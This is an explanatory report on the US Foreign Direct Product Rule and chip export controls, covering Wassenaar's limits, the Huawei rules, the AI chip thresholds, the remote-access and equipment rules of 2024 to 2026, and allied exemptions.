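# The US Foreign Direct Product Rule and chip export controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

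## What is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and what could Wassenaar not do?

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) is a family of US regulations that bring certain goods made outside the United States under US export control because their makers used American technology, software or tools. A company in Taiwan or the Netherlands that wants to ship such a good to a restricted buyer needs a licence from the US government, even if no American takes part in the sale and the good never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rule as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses. Since 2020 the rule has been one of the US government's main tools for keeping advanced chips, and the machines that make them,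 out of China.

An ordinary export ban stops goods that leave the United States, but much of the chip industry is in other countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan among the places with chokepoints in the supply chain. Before October 2022, Chinese firms could also get controlled US machines and spare parts without a licence by going through partners in other countries.

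Japan ran into the same difficulty in 2019, when it began requiring individual licences for sales of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. The move was legal and defeated much of the control's purpose.

A government in this position can persuade the other producing countries to adopt the same controls, or it can extend its own law to their companies. The established forum for persuading them was the Wassenaar Arrangement.

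### How Wassenaar works

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is a voluntary export control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods. It succeeded COCOM, the committee through which the Western allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, said in *General Debate Statement* that membership had grown from 33 founding states to 42. Members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Russia. China, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members, though the last three copy its control lists into their own law.

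Wassenaar's members maintain two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies. They revise the lists once a year, and every member must agree to every change. Each government then writes the changes into its national law and decides for itself whether to license a given sale. Members cannot block one another's exports, as they could under COCOM, and Wassenaar cannot force a government to refuse a sale.

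Allen and Goldston estimate that adding an item to the Wassenaar control list can take up to three years even when nobody obstructs it, while the chip industry releases new chips every year or two. The bigger problem was that the United States wanted controls aimed at China, and Wassenaar's founding document includes the sentence "This arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states".

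The Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the US chip industry's trade body, wrote in a January comment to BIS that Wassenaar members list an item for its technical characteristics, and only if it has a clear connection to conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Members generally don't list items because of concerns about a particular country, economic security, technological leadership or human rights. The association therefore believed that a proposal to control a commercial chip because China might use it to build up its computing industry would have failed, mainly because most members would have thought it outside the mandate.

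### Russia's veto

Many accounts blame Russia instead. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says Russia has used its veto to block updates to the lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Allen and Goldston think consensus on anything geopolitically important is unfeasible while Russia is a member.

Neither account explains why Washington turned to the FDPR in the first place. BIS issued the first of its Huawei rules in May 2020, almost two years before the invasion, and the chip industry's diagnosis of the mandate also preceded the invasion by about six weeks. The pandemic also contributed to the delay. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) records that the members held no plenary between 2019 and the end of 2022.

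Russia has not blocked everything. In December 2024 the members adopted new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal alloy powders for 3D printing, and clarified an entry on coated substrates for semiconductor manufacturing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). A year later they revised the entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater cameras and lights that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no changes to the controls on chips or chipmaking equipment. The next plenary is in December 2026, and its outcome was not yet known on 5 December.

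SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls the recent changes incremental, which seems right. Wassenaar's members can still agree on items such as parachutes, but not on others that the European Union has added to its own control list. In May 2025 the EU's member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control these additional items, and the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added them to the list, which binds every EU exporter. Russia had blocked Wassenaar from adopting them, according to Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), and trade lawyers call the workaround "Wassenaar minus one".

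The Commission did the same again in 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the additions included equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern), machines that clean single wafers, and some advanced computing chips. They took effect on 20 November 2026. The 2025 Wassenaar plenary announced no such additions, so they probably come from the side commitments rather than from Wassenaar itself.

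### What allied governments could do alone

In early 2022 the Dutch and the Japanese mostly did not control machines that Wassenaar had not listed, and their laws did little to encourage it. The Semiconductor Industry Association reviewed the export laws of nine chip-producing countries and found that most worked in much the same way. An exporter needs a licence for an item on a regime list, and officials normally grant it unless they see a risk of diversion to weapons or to a sanctioned destination. An exporter may ship an unlisted item without a licence unless a "catch-all" clause applies. These clauses cover goods bound for a weapons-of-mass-destruction programme or, in the EU, for a military user in a country under an arms embargo.

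Countries' legal powers to impose their own controls varied. Israel could not aim a control at a single country without amending its export order, and a company that lost business to a control without a clear military purpose could sue the government. Singapore's parliament would have had to change the law. Japan's statute was vague enough to leave officials some discretion, and the trade ministry was known to quietly ask companies not to export things that no rule covered. South Korea could stop companies from transferring technology they had developed with state money, but that law did not cover machines or chips. Taiwan went furthest, restricting exports to China of twelve categories of wafer-fabrication equipment and keeping its own list of suspect foreign buyers.

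The old system did work for EUV machines, which were already on the Wassenaar list and so needed a Dutch export licence. Dutch officials commonly left applications to sell advanced chipmaking equipment to China unanswered, or attached conditions that made the sale pointless, and they coordinated this with Washington. This was legal because each Wassenaar member grants licences at its own discretion. But it depended on the machines being listed and on the cooperation of the government in the only country that made them.

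The association's view that France and Germany had no national authority to control unlisted chip items now looks too strict. The association itself acknowledged that Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control an unlisted item for reasons of "public security", though it observed that no EU country had used the clause to target a particular country. In June 2023 the Netherlands invoked Article 9 to require licences for chipmaking equipment that had been free to export. Japan imposed similar controls on 23 types of equipment that year under a 1949 statute. Hogan Lovells notes that France and Germany have since adopted their own national lists.

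Allen and Goldston conclude that the allies were held back by limited political will and enforcement capacity as well as limited legal authority. The legal gap they identify is that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the FDPR. A Dutch control covers exports from the Netherlands, but not goods that a factory in a third country makes with Dutch technology.

### Two older tools: the de minimis rule and the Entity List

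The United States had ways to apply its export rules to goods abroad long before 2020. The simplest is the de minimis rule. If controlled American content makes up more than a set share of a foreign-made product's value, the product is "subject to the EAR", meaning that US export rules apply to it wherever it is. The threshold is usually 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few countries under the strictest US restrictions. BIS can also set it at zero for particular goods, as it later did for some chipmaking equipment.

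Take a machine that a company outside the United States builds and sells for \$100, with \$20 of controlled American parts in it:

controlled US content ÷ value of the finished machine = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

That is below 25%, so the de minimis rule does not apply to the machine. With \$26 of controlled parts, it would. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination count towards the total, so the builder could add another \$30 of ordinary American screws and cables without changing the result. A builder just over the threshold can get back under it by replacing a few American components with Japanese ones.

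The Entity List, kept by BIS, restricts exports according to who the buyer is. It names foreign companies, institutions and people whose activities the US government judges contrary to its national security or foreign policy interests. Anyone who wants to send them goods subject to the EAR needs a licence, often even for goods that other buyers in the same country could receive without one. The Allen and Goldston survey finds nothing as broad among US allies. The EU has to use sanctions law to single out a company, and Japan's list covers only entities with links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

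However, the Entity List applies only to goods that are already subject to the EAR. The \$100 machine is not, so its builder can sell it to a company on the list without a US license.

### The test, step by step

The FDPR closes that gap by looking at how a product was made instead of what parts it contains. The rule has several versions, each with its own conditions. BIS set out the versions of the time as checklists in a guidance page, *General Prohibition No. 3*, archived in December 2020. The rule has since moved to another section of the EAR and gained new versions, but the steps in applying it still follow the same order.

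1. **How did the maker produce the item?** There are two ways to meet this condition. The item may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, meaning the immediate result of using it; a chip design that engineers in Shenzhen draw with American design software is an example. Or it may come out of a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology, or that contains a "major component" which is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, and includes testing equipment. One indispensable machine in a factory is enough.

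2. **What is the item?** Some versions apply only if the finished product is itself on the US control list. Others drop this condition, or replace it with a different one.

3. **Where is it going, and what does the exporter know?** A version may name a group of countries, or it may name buyers. In the second case BIS puts a footnote beside a company's entry on the Entity List, and that footnote designation switches on a particular version of the FDPR for sales to that company. The exporter must have "knowledge" that the item is on its way there. The EAR define knowledge broadly: awareness of a high probability counts, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence.

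4. **Does the sale need a licence, and will BIS grant one?** If the answers so far bring the item under the EAR, the exporter still has to check whether a licence requirement applies to this product, buyer and destination, and whether an exception lifts it. For a buyer with a footnote designation the requirement comes with the designation. BIS then reviews the application under a stated policy, which may be case by case or a "presumption of denial". For US-controlled chips to China the policy has generally been a presumption of denial, which Allen and Goldston describe as a licence requirement in law and a ban in practice.

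The conditions within a version are cumulative, so one "no" takes the item out of it, though another version may still apply.

Most of the rule's breadth comes from the first step. The Entity List version in the 2020 guidance names sixteen categories of technology and software in electronics, computing and telecommunications. Half of them, such as 3E991, are in the lowest tier of the US control list, which covers items that the US controls unilaterally and only lightly. Practically every chip factory in the world uses American machines, and most of those machines depend on technology in one of the sixteen categories.

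This test gives a different result for the \$100 machine. Suppose its builder checks every unit with an American test instrument that is essential to production and is a direct product of technology in category 3E991. If the builder knows that the buyer is a Chinese company with a footnote designation, it needs a US licence under the wording that BIS adopted later in 2020. The 20% share of American parts is irrelevant, and the builder would need a licence even if the machine contained none. To avoid the requirement, the builder would have to replace the instrument in its own factory, and possibly others like it, rather than redesign the machine. If the buyer were a Chinese company with no designation, and the machine were on no control list, that version of the rule would not apply and the sale could go ahead.

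A foreign company has practical reasons to comply with US export controls, even though they are not its own country's law. BIS can fine the company and cut it off from American goods and technology. Being cut off is usually the more serious threat for a chipmaker whose production line depends on American machines, software and spare parts.

### From 1959 to 2020

The United States adopted the first version of the rule in 1959 to close a loophole in its Cold War export controls. A company that could not export a sensitive product from the United States might instead export the know-how, make the product abroad and ship it to the Soviet bloc from there.

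For six decades the rule stayed close to that purpose. *General Prohibition No. 3* sets out three conditions for the long-standing national security version. The American technology must be sensitive enough that its recipient would normally give a written assurance about its use, the foreign product must itself be under national security controls, and the product must be headed to one of a group of countries of concern, including China. In the 2010s, when Washington moved less sensitive military items and many satellites from the State Department's arms regulations into the EAR, BIS added parallel versions for those goods, which also applied only if the foreign product was a controlled military or space item.

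The condition on the finished product was a major reason the old rule stayed uncontroversial. Most goods under US national security controls are also on the Wassenaar dual-use list, so the rule largely backed up controls that the other members had accepted in principle. It stopped companies from evading those controls by moving production, but gave Washington little power over unlisted goods. Our \$100 machine is on no list, so the rule would not have covered it, however many American tools its builder used.

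Congress gave the export control system a permanent legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, after presidents had maintained it for years under emergency powers. In May 2019 BIS placed Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List. Huawei could still buy chips that it designed and Taiwanese factories made, because they were foreign goods with little or no American content and most were not on any control list. A year later BIS wrote a new version of the FDPR for Huawei that no longer required the finished product to be a controlled item.

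## How did the rule reach Huawei's chips and then AI chips for China?

### May 2020: chips that Huawei designed

In early 2020 Huawei designed its best phone processors through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and paid TSMC to manufacture them. TSMC, based in Taiwan, is the largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. BIS wrote its new version of the FDPR to target that arrangement. It created footnote 1 to the Entity List and applied it to Huawei and 114 of its affiliates outside the United States.

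BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), the notice that introduced the rule, brought two kinds of item under US control: chip designs that Huawei produced with listed US technology or software, and chips that a foreign foundry made from a Huawei design, if an essential machine in the foundry was a product of listed US technology. TSMC would have needed a US licence to deliver even a chip that HiSilicon had designed with purely Chinese software, because TSMC's plant used such machines.

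The rule took effect on 15 May without prior consultation, as the 2018 export control act allows. Foundries that had already started making chips for Huawei could ship them until 14 September.

### August 2020: chips that anyone designed

MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, sells standard processors to many phone makers, and TSMC makes them on production lines full of American equipment. If Huawei had ordered a million of these chips in June 2020, MediaTek could have filled the order without a US licence, because the May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed. The order would have met all the rule's other conditions.

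BIS closed this gap on 17 August. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) requires a licence whenever a company marked with footnote 1 on the Entity List is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediate consignee or end user. Coverage still depends on the foundry's equipment, but the rule applies "no matter from whose design" the foundry makes the chip. The rule also covers items that will go into a part or product that Huawei makes, buys or orders, so MediaTek could not avoid it by selling the processor to a company that assembles circuit boards for Huawei.

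Public comments on the May rule prompted the change. Some commenters had described how Huawei could keep buying chips, and BIS agreed that this was unfair to sellers whose comparable products already needed a licence. BIS also wanted to stop Huawei from developing its own chipsets using a foundry's design rules, which are the specifications a chip must meet for the foundry to make it. Another commenter said that many companies contribute to a modern chip and asked BIS to exclude chips for which Huawei had supplied only specifications. BIS instead dropped the design test, which made the rule easier to apply and much wider.

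BIS turned down a trade association that wanted an exemption for older chips, such as radio components made with 28-nanometre or coarser processes. But it softened the licensing policy a little. It would consider applications case by case for items that could support only equipment below the 5G level, and would presume denial for the rest. The same notice added 38 Huawei affiliates in 21 destinations, mostly cloud businesses and laboratories, to the Entity List.

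### What happened to Huawei

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei after the May 2020 rule and told investors in July that it did not plan to ship to Huawei after 14 September. Huawei had accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said in August 2020 that production of its most advanced Kirin phone processors would end in mid-September.

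Huawei had briefly been the world's largest smartphone maker that spring. According to its annual reports, its total revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, and its consumer revenue halved, from 483 billion to 243 billion. The chip rules were not the only cause. Huawei had already lost access to Google's apps in 2019, and in November 2020 it sold its budget phone brand, Honor, though largely because it could not get chips for Honor's phones.

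Huawei could still buy many products from suppliers that had a licence. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, received permission to sell it 4G processors, so Huawei's main 2021 phone, the P50, had no 5G. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences that allowed Huawei's suppliers to sell it up to \$61 billion of goods, according to figures released by a congressional committee. Actual sales may have been much lower, but approvals on that scale are hard to reconcile with a near-total ban.

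The Huawei rule applied to chips whether or not they were advanced, and to other products too. The best-known penalty under it concerned hard disks. Seagate, an American company with factories in Asia, kept selling to Huawei after its two competitors had stopped. Between August 2020 and September 2021 it shipped about 7.4 million drives worth \$1.1 billion. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay \$300 million, then the largest penalty BIS had imposed on its own and more than twice what BIS estimated Seagate had earned from the sales. According to BIS, Seagate had considered only the last stage of manufacturing when it decided that the rule did not apply to its drives, and should have considered the whole process, including the testing equipment.

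In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new Kirin processor. The Canadian firm TechInsights took it apart and concluded that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process. The process was about five years behind TSMC's, but more advanced than many in Washington had expected from a company without EUV lithography machines. Huawei's consumer revenue recovered to 339 billion yuan in 2024.

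SMIC probably needed a US licence for those chips too, because it uses American machines and the August rule also covers transfers within China. In 2024, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, told Congress that SMIC had potentially broken the rule. But SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, so BIS had less leverage over it than over TSMC. The rule set Huawei back about three years in phones and helped give SMIC a large customer that could no longer buy from TSMC.

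### October 2022: from a company to a class of chips

In late August 2022 the US government turned to AI chips. It sent letters to Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of these chips, restricting their sales to China (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, but on 7 October BIS issued a general rule covering AI chips, the computers that contain them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). BIS later said the rule was meant to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts" (BIS, 2023).

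The rule revised one version of the FDPR and created two more, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers*. All three took effect on 21 October. The table compares them with the Huawei version. In every case the item must also be a product of listed American technology, software or equipment.

| Version | Foreign-made goods covered | Buyer or destination in the original rule |
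|---|---|---|
| Entity List, footnote 1 (August 2020) | Any item | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Entity List, footnote 4 (October 2022) | Any item | 28 organisations already on the Entity List |
| Advanced computing (October 2022) | Chips above a performance threshold, and computers containing them | China |
| Supercomputer (October 2022) | Any item | A supercomputer in China |

Footnote 4 places almost the same restrictions on its 28 organisations as footnote 1 places on Huawei. The 28 include SenseTime, which develops facial recognition, the chip designer Phytium and China's National University of Defense Technology. In the BIS text of April 2026, the two footnotes have the same conditions on buyers. The list of American technologies that can trigger the restrictions has grown from the original 16 categories to 24 for footnote 1 and 26 for footnote 4. Footnote 4's two extra categories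 cover encryption.

The supercomputer version of the rule depends on how an item will be used. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations per second within a space of 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a large lecture hall. An ordinary cable or cooling pump could need a licence if its maker used listed American technology and knew the part was going into such a machine in China.

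The advanced computing version departed further from the earlier rule than the Footnote 1 and Footnote 4 versions did. Those footnotes apply to named buyers, who can evade them by buying through another company. The advanced computing version applied to a kind of chip and a whole country, so a Chinese university, an online retailer and an army laboratory all faced the same restriction. The United States also wrote the control-list entry for these chips, 3A090, on its own, whereas the old national security version had mostly reinforced Wassenaar's lists.

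BIS set the threshold with a simple formula, now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip at the time, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The controls covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met the data-transfer threshold.

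Nvidia designs these chips in California, but TSMC makes almost all of them in Taiwan, and they could be shipped from there to Shenzhen without entering the United States. They contained too little American content for the de minimis rule to apply, but the advanced computing FDPR covered them because they were designed and made with American tools. The FDPR applied regardless of the designer's nationality, so a European or Taiwanese company could not supply China with an equivalent chip from the same foundry.

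The rule also restricted which chips factories outside China could make for Chinese designers. It covered production technology that a company headquartered in China had developed for a chip above the threshold, so such a company could no longer freely send its design to TSMC. Biren, a Shanghai company with an AI chip meant to rival Nvidia's, lost access to TSMC within weeks.

### October 2023: more chips and more countries

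Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800. It had the same processing power as the A100, but Nvidia cut the speed of its connection to other chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which took it outside the control. In October 2023 BIS removed the connection-speed condition. It also added a measure of performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip, so that buyers could not get around the control by combining many small chips.

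Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just under the new limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, and one of the rule's thresholds is 2,400. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, but it agreed that summer to allow sales.

From 17 November 2023, the 2023 rule also required a licence for AI chips going to more than forty further countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and BIS widened the advanced computing FDPR to match. A separate requirement covered companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It applies to these companies anywhere in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore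 needs a licence just as its parent does.

At the same time, BIS added two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List under footnote 4, 13 entities in all. Foundries now needed a licence to send them any chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

### How chips still got through

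In October 2024 TechInsights opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. But it had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency company Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

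Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who co-wrote the survey of allied laws, wrote in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two of these dies, so two million would be enough for about a million processors, less any that fail in packaging. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If both figures are roughly right, TSMC supplied Huawei with the equivalent of several years of Huawei's own production after the FDPR was supposed to have cut off that supply.

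Two versions of the rule should have prevented this. Footnote 1 covered Huawei as the end user, and the advanced computing version covered a powerful chip from a Chinese designer. But footnote 1 applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of Huawei's involvement, and a foundry that sees only a design and a customer's name may not have it. The advanced computing version depended on the finished chip's performance, and the foundry largely had to rely on its customer for that information.

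In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and began requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption only if the chip's designer is approved or a trusted packaging company provides evidence that the chip has too few transistors. Reuters reported in April 2025 that a Commerce Department investigation could cost TSMC \$1 billion or more, over three times the Seagate penalty, because BIS can impose fines of up to twice the value of the transactions.

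Smugglers also bought Nvidia chips in other countries and sent them to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to be much use for judging the trend, but even 10,000 chips would fill a substantial data centre.

A third route, renting time on controlled chips in a data centre outside China, for example in Malaysia, was legal. BIS had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The chips' owner therefore needed no licence to rent them to a Chinese company.

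### The rules since November 2026

Washington loosened one control in January 2026 before it tightened others. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. The H200 is still subject to the FDPR and still needs a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, and one of its conditions is that the chip must already be on sale in the United States. The H200 has more than three times the TPP of the A100, which BIS set out to block in 2022.

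On 19 November 2026 an interim rule on rented computing took effect. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit works out as:

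12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by spreading the work across several sites. A data centre that later takes on Chinese customers may then need a licence, and a data centre that already served them above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

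The rule also requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Foundries have fewer ways to overcome the presumption about advanced logic chips when the designer is in a restricted country or has a parent company there.

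These changes affect licence requirements, but the advanced computing FDPR itself stays in force. BIS had extended it to every destination under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden administration plan to license AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied. The November rule formally repeals most of the plan but keeps the FDPR's worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

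The new data centre control depends on that scope. Suppose a company ships 1,000 H100s from Taiwan to a data centre in Ireland. Under the 2023 wording, the FDPR would not normally have covered the shipment because Ireland was not a restricted destination. Now the chips are subject to the EAR when they leave Taiwan and remain so in Ireland. No licence is required if the customers are Irish banks, but the operator needs one if it later decides to rent all the chips to a Chinese AI company.

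The version of the FDPR for AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, probably no longer exists. The Diffusion Rule added it, but the November rule deletes the control-list entry it relied on.

Footnotes 1 and 4 remain, though it is less clear which companies they cover. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions, including the footnotes, to foreign companies at least half owned by listed entities. It then suspended this change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has prolonged the suspension, a foundry must now check both its customer and the customer's owners against the list.

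## What did the December 2024 equipment rule control, and why were the Netherlands and Japan exempt?

China can also make advanced chips itself, but its factories need foreign machines to do so. From October 2022, American companies needed licences to supply advanced chip plants in China. Dutch, Japanese and other foreign toolmakers could often supply the same plants without a US licence, even when their machines contained chips made with American tools. On 2 December 2024, BIS extended the FDPR to such machines but exempted most shipments from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, where the American toolmakers' main rivals are based.

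### Two new versions of the FDPR

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two versions of the FDPR, which companies had to follow from 31 December. The semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) rule covers the most sensitive machines when the exporter knows they are going to Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, which mostly means China. The footnote 5 rule covers a much wider range of machines, but only when a company with a footnote 5 designation on the Entity List is a party to the sale or will use the machine in its own equipment.

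The SME rule applies to machines that BIS considers specific to advanced-node chips, including certain lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning machines. One new entry covers nanoimprint machines, which stamp a circuit pattern onto a wafer, if they can align one layer with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. Another covers machines that deposit tungsten into very narrow features.

The footnote 5 rule also covers machines that ordinary chip plants use. BIS put many of these in two new control-list entries, ECCNs 3B993 and 3B994. 3B993 includes inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less, and 3B994 includes optical machines that measure the three-dimensional shape of a circuit. BIS decided that neither group justified a licence requirement for every buyer in China. It also moved seven types of machine out of the country-wide control and into 3B993, including some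 older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV. A Chinese plant without a footnote 5 designation that made only older chips could therefore buy some machines more easily than before.

BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List on the same day, but it gave the footnote 5 designation to only nine of them and to seven that were already listed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The 16 include companies in the group of SMIC, the foundry that made Huawei's 2023 phone processor.

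BIS expected the whole package, which also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, to add only 75 licence applications a year. That is very few for a rule that could cover advanced chipmaking machines from almost anywhere, but companies rarely apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse, and the largest foreign sellers did not need to apply.

### One chip is enough

Earlier versions of the FDPR depended on how a company made the finished product. Under the two new versions, a listed machine also meets the rule's product test if it contains a component from a plant that uses certain American technology or tools, wherever the machine was assembled.

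Chips are the most important components under the rule because every modern chipmaking machine needs them to run its motors, pumps and sensors. BIS studied supply-chain data and concluded that American tools are so common in chip plants that it could presume any chip had passed through at least one. The rule counts packaging and testing as part of making a chip.

BIS turned this presumption into a warning for exporters, called Red Flag 26. A listed machine that contains a chip probably falls under the rule, and the exporter must resolve the question before shipping. In principle, an exporter could do so by tracing every chip to plants that use no relevant American tools, but hardly any such plants exist. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) reads the rule as applying to machines that contain any chip, regardless of where the chip was made.

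Suppose the \$100 machine from the earlier examples is an etching machine of a type covered by the SME rule. Its builder removes all \$20 of American parts and replaces every American tool in its own factory. The machine still contains a \$1 control chip from a Taiwanese plant that uses American equipment, so the rule applies to a sale to China.

If the \$1 chip comes from the United States instead, the de minimis rule gives the same result. BIS set the threshold at zero for these machines when they contain an American chip:

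1 ÷ 100 = 1%, which is above 0%

The machine would have been far outside US control under the usual 25% threshold. Allen and Goldston write that effectively all chips worldwide now count as American. The two cases are legally separate, but an equipment maker has no practical way to avoid either.

### The exemptions

Most exporters of machines under the SME rule can avoid the licence requirement in one of two ways. The simpler way is to ship from a country on the exempt-country list, Supplement No. 4 to Part 742 of the EAR. The list has 33 countries: every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It omits South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, which all have substantial chip or equipment industries.

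An exporter in any other country is exempt if that country has "equivalent" controls. BIS considers controls equivalent only if the country has the machine on its own control list and applies the same licence review policy as the United States. An exporter that is unsure can ask BIS for an opinion.

Neither exemption applies to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Otherwise a Chinese company could buy a Dutch toolmaker and ship its machines home without a US licence.

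The exemptions from the footnote 5 rule depend on where the machine ships from, who owns the exporter and the machine's ECCN. Suppose a footnote 5 plant in China wants to buy an inspection machine under 3B993 and an optical measuring machine under 3B994. Both contain chips, so both meet the product test. The table shows whether the seller needs a US licence under the footnote 5 rule.

| Seller | Inspection machine (3B993) | Optical measuring machine (3B994) |
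|---|---|---|
| Dutch firm shipping from the Netherlands | No | No |
| Chinese-owned firm shipping from the Netherlands | Yes | No |
| Dutch-owned firm shipping from Singapore | Yes | No |
| Singaporean firm shipping from Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| South Korean firm shipping from South Korea | Yes, unless South Korea has an equivalent control | No |

The Dutch firm in the first row may still need a Dutch licence. If it moves the sale to a subsidiary in Singapore, it loses the exemption for the inspection machine but keeps it for the measuring machine, because the subsidiary's parent is in a country on the list. The Singaporean firm needs a licence for both machines because it has no such parent. An American company's factory in Singapore also needs a licence for both, because the United States is not on its own exempt-country list. South Korea is treated more favourably than Singapore because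 it belongs to Country Group A:5, a US list of close partners.

Dutch ownership helps the subsidiary only under the footnote 5 rule. Under the SME rule, it would need a US licence to ship a covered machine from Singapore to any plant in China, as its local competitor would, unless Singapore had equivalent controls.

Sellers without an exemption may still get a licence. BIS reviews their applications case by case when a foreign machine that needs no US licence can do the same job, unless the designated company's entry on the Entity List sets a different policy. The Singaporean firm could point out that its customer can buy a similar machine from Japan.

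### The official reason and its limits

BIS said it exempted the listed countries from the footnote 5 rule because their governments belong to multilateral regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern".

Wassenaar membership and the legal authority to control unlisted goods do not explain which countries are on the exemption list. South Korea has both, yet BIS left it off. Iceland is on the list but is not a Wassenaar member, though it belongs to other export control regimes. A country can also have the authority to control a machine without using that authority.

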